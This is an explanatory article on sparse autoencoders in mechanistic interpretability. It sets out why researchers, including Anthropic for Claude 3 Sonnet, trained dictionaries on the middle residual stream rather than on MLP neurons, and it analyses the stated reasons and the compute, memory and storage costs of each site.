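# Why large-scale sparse autoencoders moved from MLP neurons to the middle residual stream

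## The residual stream, MLP layers and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one to split them into parts that a person can understand. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Two of its best-known uses come from Anthropic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the neurons of a single-layer language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Whether the reasons for that move hold up depends largely on what the neurons and the residual stream are and how many numbers each contains.

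### The residual stream

Claude and similar language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, looked up in a table. It then passes through a stack of blocks, each with two layers. The attention layer brings in information from other token positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately.

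Neither layer replaces the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After block $l$ it is

$$x^{(l)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(\text{attn}^{(k)} + \text{mlp}^{(k)}\right)$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers so far. Every term has the same width, $d_{\text{model}}$, which runs from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

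The stream does no processing itself. A layer "reads" it by multiplying it by a weight matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector, and layers have no other way to pass information to one another. The model also normalises the vector before each read, but apart from a change of scale, this step can be folded into the neighbouring weights, and the theory mostly leaves it out. An early layer's output stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

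The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons communicating through it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons upstream outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and so do the neurons downstream. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues called such a vector a bottleneck activation and expected it to be unusually hard to interpret, which was a major reason they gave for not studying the stream directly. Less than three years later, researchers at the same company chose the stream for their largest dictionaries.

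### One MLP layer, step by step

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write the whole of an MLP layer in one line. Split into its stages, it reads

$$a = \sigma\left(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(x) + b_{\text{in}}\right), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad x' = x + m$$

where $\gamma$ is the normalisation and $\sigma$ a nonlinear function. The one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues has small enough numbers to follow. At each token position the MLP layer reads the 128 numbers of the residual stream. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands them to 512. The nonlinearity then acts on each of the 512 separately; in this model it is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The 512 results, the vector $a$, are the MLP neurons. The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ projects them back down to 128 numbers, the vector $m$, which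 is the MLP output. The model adds $m$ to the stream, and the layer is done.

| Site | Content | Width | Width in the one-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons ($a$) | hidden activations of one MLP layer, after the nonlinearity | $d_{\text{MLP}}$ | 512 |
| MLP output ($m$) | what that layer adds to the stream | $d_{\text{model}}$ | 128 |
| Residual stream ($x$) | the embedding plus everything that layers have added so far | $d_{\text{model}}$ | 128 |

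Researchers speak loosely of training "on the MLP" for both of the first two rows, which makes them easy to confuse. Bricken and colleagues trained on the neurons, while *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses autoencoders on the outputs of MLP and attention layers. A linear map from 512 neuron activations to 128 output values has to discard information, so at least 384 independent directions of change in the neurons leave the MLP output unchanged and have no effect on the rest of the model. An autoencoder on the neurons still has to reconstruct variation along those directions, which is absent from the input to an autoencoder on the MLP output.

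The MLP output and the residual stream have the same width, so any compute saved by training a sparse autoencoder on one instead of on the MLP neurons would also be saved by training on the other. The MLP output contains only one layer's contribution to the residual stream, which is the sum of all contributions up to that point.

### Features and superposition

The simplest way to interpret an MLP layer, describing what each neuron responds to, usually fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

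The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic script", that the model represents as a direction in its activations. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can fit far more that are nearly at right angles, and superposition uses this extra room.

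Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in very small networks. In one experiment they trained a network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented more of them, at narrower angles. The narrower angles cause interference, because an active feature also looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. This interference stays low when features are rarely active, because two such features are very seldom active together and a nonlinearity can filter out faint false signals.

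Superposition in the residual stream differs somewhat from superposition among MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues argue that in the stream it is a form of storage. Earlier layers have already computed the feature, the model compresses it, and later layers recover it. The interference between two features is the dot product of their directions. Among MLP neurons, the model computes with more features than it has neurons, and the nonlinearity adds further interference that Gurnee and colleagues say is not fully understood.

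Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four features that never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for the first two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features. Because of this argument and supporting experiments, they stopped trying to build models with neurons that each represent one feature, and instead decomposed the activations of ordinary models after training.

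Everything above concerns one layer at a time. A model may also spread a feature over several layers (cross-layer superposition), and this possibility later became one of the arguments for training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer's activations are sums of a few feature directions drawn from a large set, it should be possible to learn the set from examples. Take an activation vector $x$ of width $n$, from whichever site, and a dictionary of $m$ directions, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives the form that the company went on to use for Claude 3 Sonnet:

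$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i \,\lVert W_{d,i} \rVert_2$$

The first equation is the encoder, which turns the $n$ activations into $m$ non-negative numbers, one for each unit, or latent, of the dictionary. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of directions, where column $W_{d,i}$ is the direction for latent $i$ and $f_i$ is its weight. Anthropic's papers call the latents features, but it is safer to use separate terms, because a latent is something the autoencoder has learned and may not match anything the model uses.

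The loss, averaged over many tokens, combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on every active latent. The penalty is proportional to the latent's strength, with coefficient $\lambda$, and pushes most latents to exactly zero on any given token. It includes the column length $\lVert W_{d,i} \rVert_2$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening the direction to match, without changing the reconstruction. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had prevented this by fixing every column at length one. A common alternative, the TopK autoencoder, keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each token and needs no such penalty.

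A trained dictionary's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. A lower L0 means a sparser description but a less accurate reconstruction, so an L0 figure means little without the reconstruction error. Anthropic reported that, for a dictionary of 131,072 latents trained on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from about 100 to 20 and raised the normalised reconstruction error from 0.03 to 0.13.

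The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the width of the input, so dictionaries of the same size can have different expansion factors at different sites. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on a 512-wide MLP layer, with expansion factors from 1× (512 latents) to 256× (131,072 latents). A dictionary of 131,072 latents on the same model's 128-wide residual stream would have an expansion factor of 1,024×. On a larger model, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses 16,384 latents on a residual stream of width 2,304, or about 7×.

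The encoder is deliberately weak. Stronger algorithms for the same problem exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might find features in the activations that the model itself cannot read. An encoder with one matrix and one ReLU is close in power to an MLP layer. The loss also does not include the activations' effects later in the model, so these effects can serve as an independent check on the latents.

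Nothing in these equations is specific to MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues noted in 2023 that the same decomposition would work on the residual stream or the outputs of attention heads.

### Why neurons have a privileged basis and the stream mostly does not

Unlike the residual stream, the MLP's neuron space has a privileged basis, meaning that its 512 axes are special. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the vector before the ReLU does not simply rotate the output. This gives features some reason to line up with individual neurons.

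The residual stream has no such step. If we replace $x$ everywhere by $Rx$, where $R$ is any rotation, and multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by $R^{\top}$ and every matrix that writes to it by $R$, the model computes the same function (again ignoring normalisation). The rotation can change every coordinate of the stream without changing that function, so an individual coordinate, such as the 57th, has no particular meaning.

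The residual stream's basis is only approximately arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream 1,280 wide, and found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer took on extreme values. In a truly arbitrary basis, large features should spread out over many coordinates. Models they trained with random rotations at every read and write performed as well as the original, so transformers do not need the special coordinates. They thought the most likely cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each parameter separately. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that rotates a network's parameters, trains it and then undoes the rotation. Plain gradient descent gives the same model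 as it would without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, found that under Adam two rotationally equivalent transformers diverge from the first training step.

In 2021 the privileged basis counted in favour of neurons. Elhage and colleagues thought MLP layers were in theory the more promising target, because they are nonlinear and wider, and because information can reach later layers without passing through them. But they added that neurons had proved much harder to understand in practice. Sparse autoencoders weaken the case for neurons further, since they can learn directions at any angle. If all the inputs are rotated, the best dictionary rotates with them and the loss stays the same. Even when sparse autoencoders are trained on neurons, the directions they learn mostly don't align with individual neurons. When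 Neel Nanda, then an outside researcher, replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, a single neuron accounted well for only 4% of the latents' directions, and a group of two to ten neurons for another 4%. The other 92% were spread over many neurons, although a statistical test still showed that the neuron basis was privileged.

### Site and depth

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder on a deep model must choose a site (which activations within a layer to decompose) and, independently, a depth (which layer to take them from). *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) keeps the site fixed at the residual stream and covers all eight layers of a small model. In 2024 work on circuits, which Anthropic summarised, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs.

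The 2023 work used a one-layer model, which has only one set of MLP neurons, so there was no choice of depth. With Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues moved from MLP neurons to the residual stream and also had to choose a layer. They gave different reasons for the two choices, and evidence for one does not automatically support the other. For instance, if the middle of a model holds the most abstract features, that is as much a reason to study the MLP neurons there as the residual stream.

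## What the laboratories said about where they trained

Other researchers began training dictionaries on the residual stream in 2021, before Anthropic did. One of their arguments was that the stream sums the outputs of every earlier layer, and Anthropic's May 2024 explanation included the same argument. Between those dates, Anthropic argued for MLP neurons and once called the residual stream a less natural place to look.

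### Residual stream dictionaries before 2024

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, fitted a single dictionary to the outputs of all 12 layers of BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT's layers also add to a shared vector, so the researchers expected the vector at any layer to be the sum of everything the lower layers had contributed, which meant one dictionary could work for every layer. They used a sparse coding algorithm with no encoder network for the same purpose as a sparse autoencoder.

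They could then follow one direction through the model. One direction responds to the word "left". At layer 0 it is equally active for every sense of the word, but by layer 4 it responds almost only to the verb, as in "he left the house". A classifier using only this direction's activation at layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5%, about as well as a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech (96.3%). In later layers, another direction responds to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets. None of its 200 strongest examples at layers 4 and 6 fit that description, compared with 64.5% at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. This kind of tracking needs a site where all layers share one set of coordinates, whereas the neurons in each MLP layer form a separate set.

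The next reason came from trying both sites. In mid-2023 Logan Smith, in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on the 2,048 MLP neurons of one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. Smith compared two separately trained dictionaries and had more confidence in directions that appeared in both. Many of the other latents almost never activated. The logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the model's output matrix to show which next tokens it makes more likely, gave no meaningful results even for the ten latents Smith rated highest.

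Smith then moved to the residual stream after the same layer. *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream* (2023) reports more than 3,000 features, compared with about 600 before. Removing a feature from the activations now had a strong and intuitive effect on the model's predictions, and the logit lens worked.

This was a quick write-up, and Smith said that comparisons with baselines were still to come. The two counts also depend on the dictionaries' sizes and training times. Most of the new features responded to single words or common word pairs, and the residual stream contains the current token's embedding, so some of the extra features may have been easy to find. The logit lens is also easier to apply to the residual stream, because directions there already have the right width for the output matrix, while a direction among MLP neurons has to pass through $W_{\text{out}}$ first.

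That September, a group that included Smith published the fuller study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). They worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which are 512 and 1,024 wide, because they found their training methods "best suited to the residual stream". On MLP layers they still found many latents that were easier to interpret than neurons, but in all but the early layers many others were dead, meaning that they never activated on any text. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, which leaves fewer usable latents than neurons and defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

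Dead latents were at least partly a result of the training method. Cunningham and colleagues had used one matrix for both encoder and decoder, which did no harm on the residual stream but some harm on MLP layers, where separate matrices kept more latents alive. By April 2024 Anthropic had a training recipe that left fewer than 1% of latents dead, and had scaled dictionaries to several million latents on both MLP neurons and the residual stream. So dead latents, a good reason to avoid MLP neurons in 2023, were a much weaker one by the time of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper.

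### October 2023: the case for MLP neurons

Weeks after Cunningham and colleagues published their work, Bricken and colleagues published theirs, which trained on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model. They called these the activations "we can't avoid needing to decompose", but their reasoning depends on the model having one layer.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues showed how to analyse a one-layer model that has attention but no MLP. Once the attention pattern is fixed, every remaining step is linear, so researchers can multiply the matrices together and describe the model as a sum of paths from input tokens to output tokens, without interpreting the numbers in the residual stream. This method could not explain the hidden activations of an MLP, because the ReLU is nonlinear. Bricken and colleagues described the one-layer transformer with an MLP as in some sense the simplest language model "we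 profoundly don't understand".

In a one-layer model, a dictionary on the residual stream would add little to one on the MLP neurons. Before the MLP layer, the stream contains only the embedding and the attention outputs, which the 2021 method already covers. After it, only a linear map to the output remains (again ignoring normalisation). In a deep model, the stream between blocks carries the results of earlier MLP layers into later ones, and multiplying weight matrices together cannot eliminate it. The October 2023 argument therefore doesn't count against using the stream in a large model. It still applies to a large model's neurons, but following it fully would require a dictionary for every MLP layer.

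Bricken and colleagues wanted to explain what an MLP layer does, and one of their tests of a good dictionary was how much of that layer's function it accounted for. In a footnote, they named the residual stream as another possible site.

### January to April 2024: the first signs of a change

In its January 2024 research update, Anthropic discussed training the language model itself so that few of its neurons are active at once. It wrote there that analysing or sparsifying the residual stream is "less natural", since the stream has no privileged basis. The remark concerned that method and was not a rejection of training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, which the company adopted within months.

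The team had trained one-layer models this way and found a neuron that responded to three unrelated kinds of text, among them "it's" and phrases like "many of". No other neuron distinguished the three, yet the model still made sensible predictions for each because the rest of the residual stream contained the missing information. Penalizing active coordinates to make the stream sparse as well makes little sense, because the stream has no privileged basis. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by learning their own directions.

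The team's second objection does bear on the choice of site. They wrote that if the goal is to understand MLP layers as components, superposition inside an MLP layer is preferable to superposition shared between that layer and the stream. This again gives priority to the MLP layer. They described the shared kind as perhaps one case of "cross-layer superposition" and promised to say more about it. Elsewhere in the update, they listed as an open problem building a small language model that shows the effect. The concept behind one of the May reasons was therefore already in print in January, but without a worked example. The company still trained its new dictionaries for an eight-layer model on MLP activations.

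Outside Anthropic, the residual stream was by then a common choice. In early 2024 Joseph Bloom, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released 12 dictionaries for a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019. Each has about 25,000 latents on a stream 768 wide, an expansion factor of 32. Bloom said he chose the stream because it makes it possible to analyse "the total sum of previous output". He hoped to see how a model builds features from earlier ones, and how the mix of features changes with depth. He did not mention training time as a reason, although he had worked hard to reduce it. An earlier dictionary with 50,000 latents had taken him 20 hours to train, and the new ones took about three.

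Anthropic's published work had started to shift toward the residual stream by April. Its researchers studied how dictionary quality improves with computing power, using the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer model, but didn't say why they chose that site. They also tested changes to their training method on both MLP neurons and the residual stream, and published a few small-model results for each.

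### May 2024: Claude 3 Sonnet

The laboratories explained the move when they reported their large training runs. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead latents | Live latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
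| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

A latent counted as dead if it was inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. All three dictionaries decompose the same vector, so they can't be used to compare sites or depths.

Templeton and colleagues explained the choice in one short paragraph. They gave two numbered reasons for the site:

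1. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, which makes a sparse autoencoder cheaper to train and to run.
2. The stream "in theory" helps with cross-layer superposition, in which several layers represent a feature jointly.

They then gave a separate reason for the depth. They had reasoned that the middle layer was likely to contain interesting, abstract features.

Anthropic stated these reasons with different degrees of confidence. It presented the first, that the narrower stream takes less compute, as a fact. Readers cannot calculate the saving, because Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, the widths of its stream and MLP layers, or the expansion factors of the three dictionaries. Only the second reason favours the stream over the MLP output, since the two are equally wide.

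The second reason is the most heavily hedged. In their discussion of limitations, Templeton and colleagues wrote that using the residual stream lets them "partially sidestep" cross-layer superposition. Because the stream is the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, it should bring together the pieces of a feature spread across those layers, but they did not think this would help with features that later layers partly represent. They added that ideally they would use transcoders, sparse networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input and so describe the layer's computation instead of a single vector. They expected cross-layer superposition to make this especially difficult.

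For the third reason, they cited three earlier works by Anthropic researchers: the eight-layer dictionaries, a 2022 paper on making neurons easier to interpret, and a recorded talk on neurons in a 40-layer model. All three concern MLP activations, so they may support the choice of a middle layer but not of the residual stream.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a survey that covers the Sonnet work, makes similar points. It describes the stream as the sum of earlier outputs and says highly abstract features are likely to be found in middle layers. As preliminary evidence for the second point, it cites an experiment by Tigges and colleagues, who found that editing the stream flipped the sentiment of a model's output most effectively in middle layers. The survey shows that interpretability researchers found these reasons plausible, but it is not evidence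 of Anthropic's own reasons.

### The comparison that Anthropic did not publish

According to the paper's list of author contributions, Hoagy Cunningham, with help from Adly Templeton, "de-risked" dictionary learning on the residual stream as opposed to MLP neurons for the Sonnet architecture. Cunningham had led the 2023 study that reported trouble with MLP layers, and had since joined Anthropic.

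De-risking an approach usually means checking that it works before committing to it, so the choice of site probably rested on tests as well as argument. But Templeton and colleagues give no results from this work, such as reconstruction errors or sparsity figures, and do not say which models Cunningham used. No results appear to have been published since, and a 2026 version of the paper leaves the sentence about de-risking unchanged. The closest published figures are the April 2024 results on one-layer and four-layer models.

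According to the list in the note, Trenton Bricken de-risked a change to the sparsity penalty in a related setting, and two colleagues then verified it as an improvement for this project. The list mentions no such verification for the residual stream. Its wording is equally consistent with a test in which the stream did better than the neurons and one in which it did about as well, or slightly worse, with fewer resources.

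### Stated and inferred reasons

People often add that the residual stream is the natural place to look because every layer reads from it and writes to it, but Anthropic did not list this as a reason for the move. That layers write to the stream is implicit in Anthropic's second reason, which works only because the stream sums what earlier layers wrote. Anthropic's explanation does not use the fact that all later layers read from the stream, although it would have been relevant. Templeton and colleagues tested their latents by changing them and watching the model's behaviour, and a change to the stream is directly available to every later layer.

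| Reason | Choice | Who gave it | Status for Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower vector, lower cost | Site | Templeton and colleagues | Stated |
| Less cross-layer superposition | Site | Templeton and colleagues | Stated, with hedges |
| Abstract features in the middle | Depth | Templeton and colleagues | Stated |
| Sum of all earlier outputs | Site | Yun and colleagues; Bloom | Implied by the cross-layer reason |
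| Fewer dead latents | Site | Cunningham and colleagues | Inferred |
| Clearer effects on the output | Site | Smith | Inferred |
| Every later layer reads it | Site | Common explanation | Inferred |

A change of purpose may also have mattered, though this too is an inference. In 2023 the team wanted to explain one component of a very small model, while in 2024 they wanted to know whether the method would work on a production model and find features relevant to safety. A single dictionary of MLP neurons suits the first aim. The middle residual stream is a better place to search for the second because it includes the output of half the model, even if it reveals less about how any one layer works.

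Published reasons like these show what a team was prepared to defend in print, but they are weaker evidence of why it made the choice. Authors write them after the work has succeeded, and a paper with more than 20 authors may compress several people's different reasons into one paragraph. The order of the reasons also doesn't show how much each one mattered. Lower compute use comes first in the list, but no statement from Anthropic settles whether the team would have chosen the residual stream if it had been as wide as the MLP layer.

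In January 2024, four months before it published the Sonnet results, Anthropic had already written about cross-layer superposition and about abstract features in the middle layers of its eight-layer model. It therefore did not invent these ideas afterwards to justify a choice that had turned out well. The dates don't show whether the ideas are correct or how much compute the choice saved.

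## What a narrower input saves in training cost

Templeton and colleagues listed lower compute first among their reasons for using the residual stream instead of MLP neurons, but gave no figures. The saving depends on what one holds fixed when comparing the two, and on how large the dictionary is relative to the model.

### Weights and operations

A dictionary with $F$ latents, trained on activation vectors of width $n$, has an $F \times n$ encoder matrix and an $n \times F$ decoder matrix. Together they have $2Fn$ weights, and the biases add only $F + n$ parameters.

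Dense training performs up to six matrix products of this size for each token. Two are the encoder's and the decoder's forward passes. The other four compute gradients for the decoder weights, the latents, the encoder weights and the bias at the input, if there is one. Each product takes about $2Fn$ operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. For $T$ training tokens this gives

$$\text{weights} \approx 2Fn, \qquad \text{operations} \approx 12\,F\,n\,T$$

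Anthropic wrote in April 2024 that, for a fixed input width, training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. Compute is also proportional to the input width.

### A million latents on 10,000 neurons

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues showed how hard scaling up might be by considering an autoencoder for an MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide. With an expansion factor of 100×, it would have a million latents and about 20 billion weights. Because many features are rare, they thought it might also need a large part of the model's training text, and could end up costing more to train than the model itself.

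That worry was reasonable. An MLP layer of this width typically belongs to a model with a residual stream 2,500 wide. Thirty-two blocks of that size have about 2.4 billion weights, so the dictionary for a single layer would have eight times as many weights as the whole model.

On the residual stream of the same model the numbers are much smaller:

| Dictionary | Width | Latents | Expansion factor | Weights | Saving |
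|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100× | 20 billion | |
| Stream, same number of latents | 2,500 | 1,000,000 | 400× | 5 billion | 4-fold |
| Stream, same expansion factor | 2,500 | 250,000 | 100× | 1.25 billion | 16-fold |

If the number of latents $F$ stays the same, only the input width $n$ falls, and the saving is 4-fold. If the expansion factor $e$ stays the same, $F = en$ falls too. The dictionary then has $2en^2$ weights, so the saving is 16-fold.

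The 4-fold figure is fairer because the 16-fold figure compares a dictionary of a million latents with one of 250,000, which can describe far fewer features. The number of latents a dictionary needs depends on how many features the activations contain, and no known rule makes that number proportional to the width. Bricken and colleagues said they did not know how the best expansion factor changes with model size.

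The actual saving may be less than 4-fold. The residual stream contains the embedding and the output of every earlier layer, so it may well hold more features than the neurons of one MLP layer. A dictionary that covers those features equally well would then need more latents. If it needs four times as many latents and trains on the same number of tokens, the saving disappears.

The residual stream's compute advantage disappears sooner if larger dictionaries also need more training. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and GPT-4. They found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew with the number of latents, $F$, roughly as $F^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $F^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. With the GPT-4 exponent, total compute grows as about $n F^{1.65}$, where $n$ is the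 input width, and the stream loses its advantage when it needs 2.3 times as many latents as the MLP neurons. This assumes that the same exponent holds for MLP neurons, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

A laboratory with a fixed compute budget would probably use the saved compute to train a larger dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found in their scaling experiments that the best number of latents grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of training steps. By that rule, a 4-fold saving in compute allows a little more than twice as many latents, trained on a little less than twice as many tokens.

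### The cost of running the model

The activations have to come from somewhere, and producing them costs the same at either site. A dictionary at the middle layer requires running the first half of the model on every training token, whether it then reads the neurons or the stream. (Stopping halfway does save compute compared with a later layer, but that is a saving from depth.)

A standard transformer block has about $12n^2$ weights, where $n$ is now the width of the stream, and running it takes two operations per weight. Running the first half of a model with $L$ blocks takes about $12n^2L$ operations per token. Training the dictionary takes $12Fn$, which is about $F/(nL)$ times as many. This ratio grows with the dictionary's width $F$, so the choice of site has a larger effect on total compute when the dictionary is wider.

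GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, can stand in for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose dimensions are not public. Its stream is 12,288 wide and it has 96 blocks, so $nL$ is about 1.2 million. With an MLP four times as wide as the stream, moving to the stream would cut the combined cost of running the model and training the dictionary by these factors:

| Latents | Dense training | With sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|
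| 1 million | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 34 million | 3.9 | 3.5 |

These are roughly the sizes of Anthropic's smallest and largest Sonnet dictionaries. The cost argument holds almost in full for the largest, on any model of roughly this shape. It is weaker for a dictionary of a million latents or fewer, particularly if training runs do not share activations.

The last column reflects savings from sparsity. Only a few latents are active on any token, so most of the arithmetic for the others can be skipped. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines (kernels) that do this for every product except the encoder's forward pass, which must compute all $F$ latents to find out which are active. This leaves one dense product out of six, for a theoretical saving of up to 6-fold. That product takes $2Fn$ operations, so training the dictionary still takes about a quarter as much compute on the residual stream as on MLP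 neurons. But total compute is smaller, and running the model makes up more of it.

A narrower input reduces only part of the memory needed for training. At four bytes per weight, the 20 billion weights in the 2023 example take up 80 gigabytes, and the Adam optimiser stores two more numbers per weight, which brings the total to 240 gigabytes. The stream version with the same number of latents needs 60 gigabytes. However, the program must also hold one number per latent for every token in the batch, and this does not depend on the input width. Gao and colleagues found that these numbers took up much of the memory in their largest runs, for which they split a dictionary of 16 million latents 512 ways.

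Gao and colleagues also show that the training method can matter about as much as the site. Anthropic spent compute training 34 million latents in its largest dictionary, and 65% of them ended up dead. Gao and colleagues had 7% dead latents in their largest dictionary, using a different initialisation and an extra loss term that added about 10% to the compute. If only 7% of Anthropic's latents had died, about 31 million would have been live, 2.7 times as many as it got.

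### Gated MLPs and mixtures of experts

The factor of four comes from a convention for MLP width that many newer models don't follow. A gated MLP layer has three weight matrices instead of the older design's two, because it multiplies two projections of its input to get the neuron activations. Keeping the total number of weights the same requires $3\,d_{\text{MLP}}\,d_{\text{model}} = 8\,d_{\text{model}}^2$, which makes the layer only 8/3 times as wide as the stream. Training the dictionary on the stream instead then saves a factor of about 2.7. Some gated models have wider MLP layers, so the saving depends on the model.

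Mixture-of-experts models instead widen the gap between the number of neurons and the width of the stream. They replace each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token. A dictionary on all the experts' neurons would have a very wide input, most of it zero on each token, while the stream is no wider than before. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, includes dictionaries for two such models, with 30 and 35 billion parameters. Their streams are only 2,048 wide, which made it practical to use an expansion factor of 64× at every layer.

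### Storage and the cost of large suites

Researchers who train many dictionaries usually save the activations to disk. The space needed is proportional to the activation width and the number of tokens, and does not depend on the number of latents. For their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues collected 10 billion MLP activation vectors of 512 numbers each, which take about 20 terabytes at four bytes per number. Activations from the 128-wide residual stream would have taken about 5 terabytes.

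The best published figures come from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's release of more than 400 dictionaries for its open Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Storing 8 billion tokens' worth of activations from one site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took about 100 tebibytes (TiB). A site four times as wide would have taken 400 TiB. The project stored about 20 pebibytes (20,480 TiB) in total. Even so, *Gemma Scope* estimates that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs at least ten times less than running the model again to regenerate them once.

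Gemma Scope puts its total compute at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Google DeepMind (2024) gave the figure as about 15% of the training compute of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Both work out to roughly $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A single dictionary needs only modest compute. Training one with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPU chips, or about a day for 8 billion tokens. At a site four times as wide, it would have taken about four days, which is tolerable for one dictionary but not for hundreds.

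Later suites are larger. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind (2025) reported about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. *Qwen-Scope* does not report total compute, but its list of widths and layers implies about 250 billion weights, all in autoencoders trained on the residual stream. Training the same number of latents on a site four times as wide would require about a trillion weights.

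A narrower input matters much less for small projects. *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes sets of 36 dictionaries, trained on 150 million tokens with one to six GPUs, for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each dictionary takes up about half a gigabyte. With an input four times as wide, it would take up about two gigabytes and still fit easily on one GPU.

### Directions that the MLP discards

A wide input also includes directions in neuron space that $W_{\text{out}}$ discards, a drawback that the weight count doesn't reflect. There are at least $d_{\text{MLP}} - d_{\text{model}}$ of these directions, which is 384 in the one-layer model and 7,500 out of 10,000 in the 2023 example.

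Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that $W_{\text{out}}$ does pass on. The autoencoder's error in reconstructing the neuron activations $a$ then splits into two parts:

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 = \lVert P(a - \hat{a}) \rVert^2 + \lVert (I - P)(a - \hat{a}) \rVert^2$$

Only the first part can change the MLP output, but the loss weights both equally, so the autoencoder uses some of its capacity on the second part.

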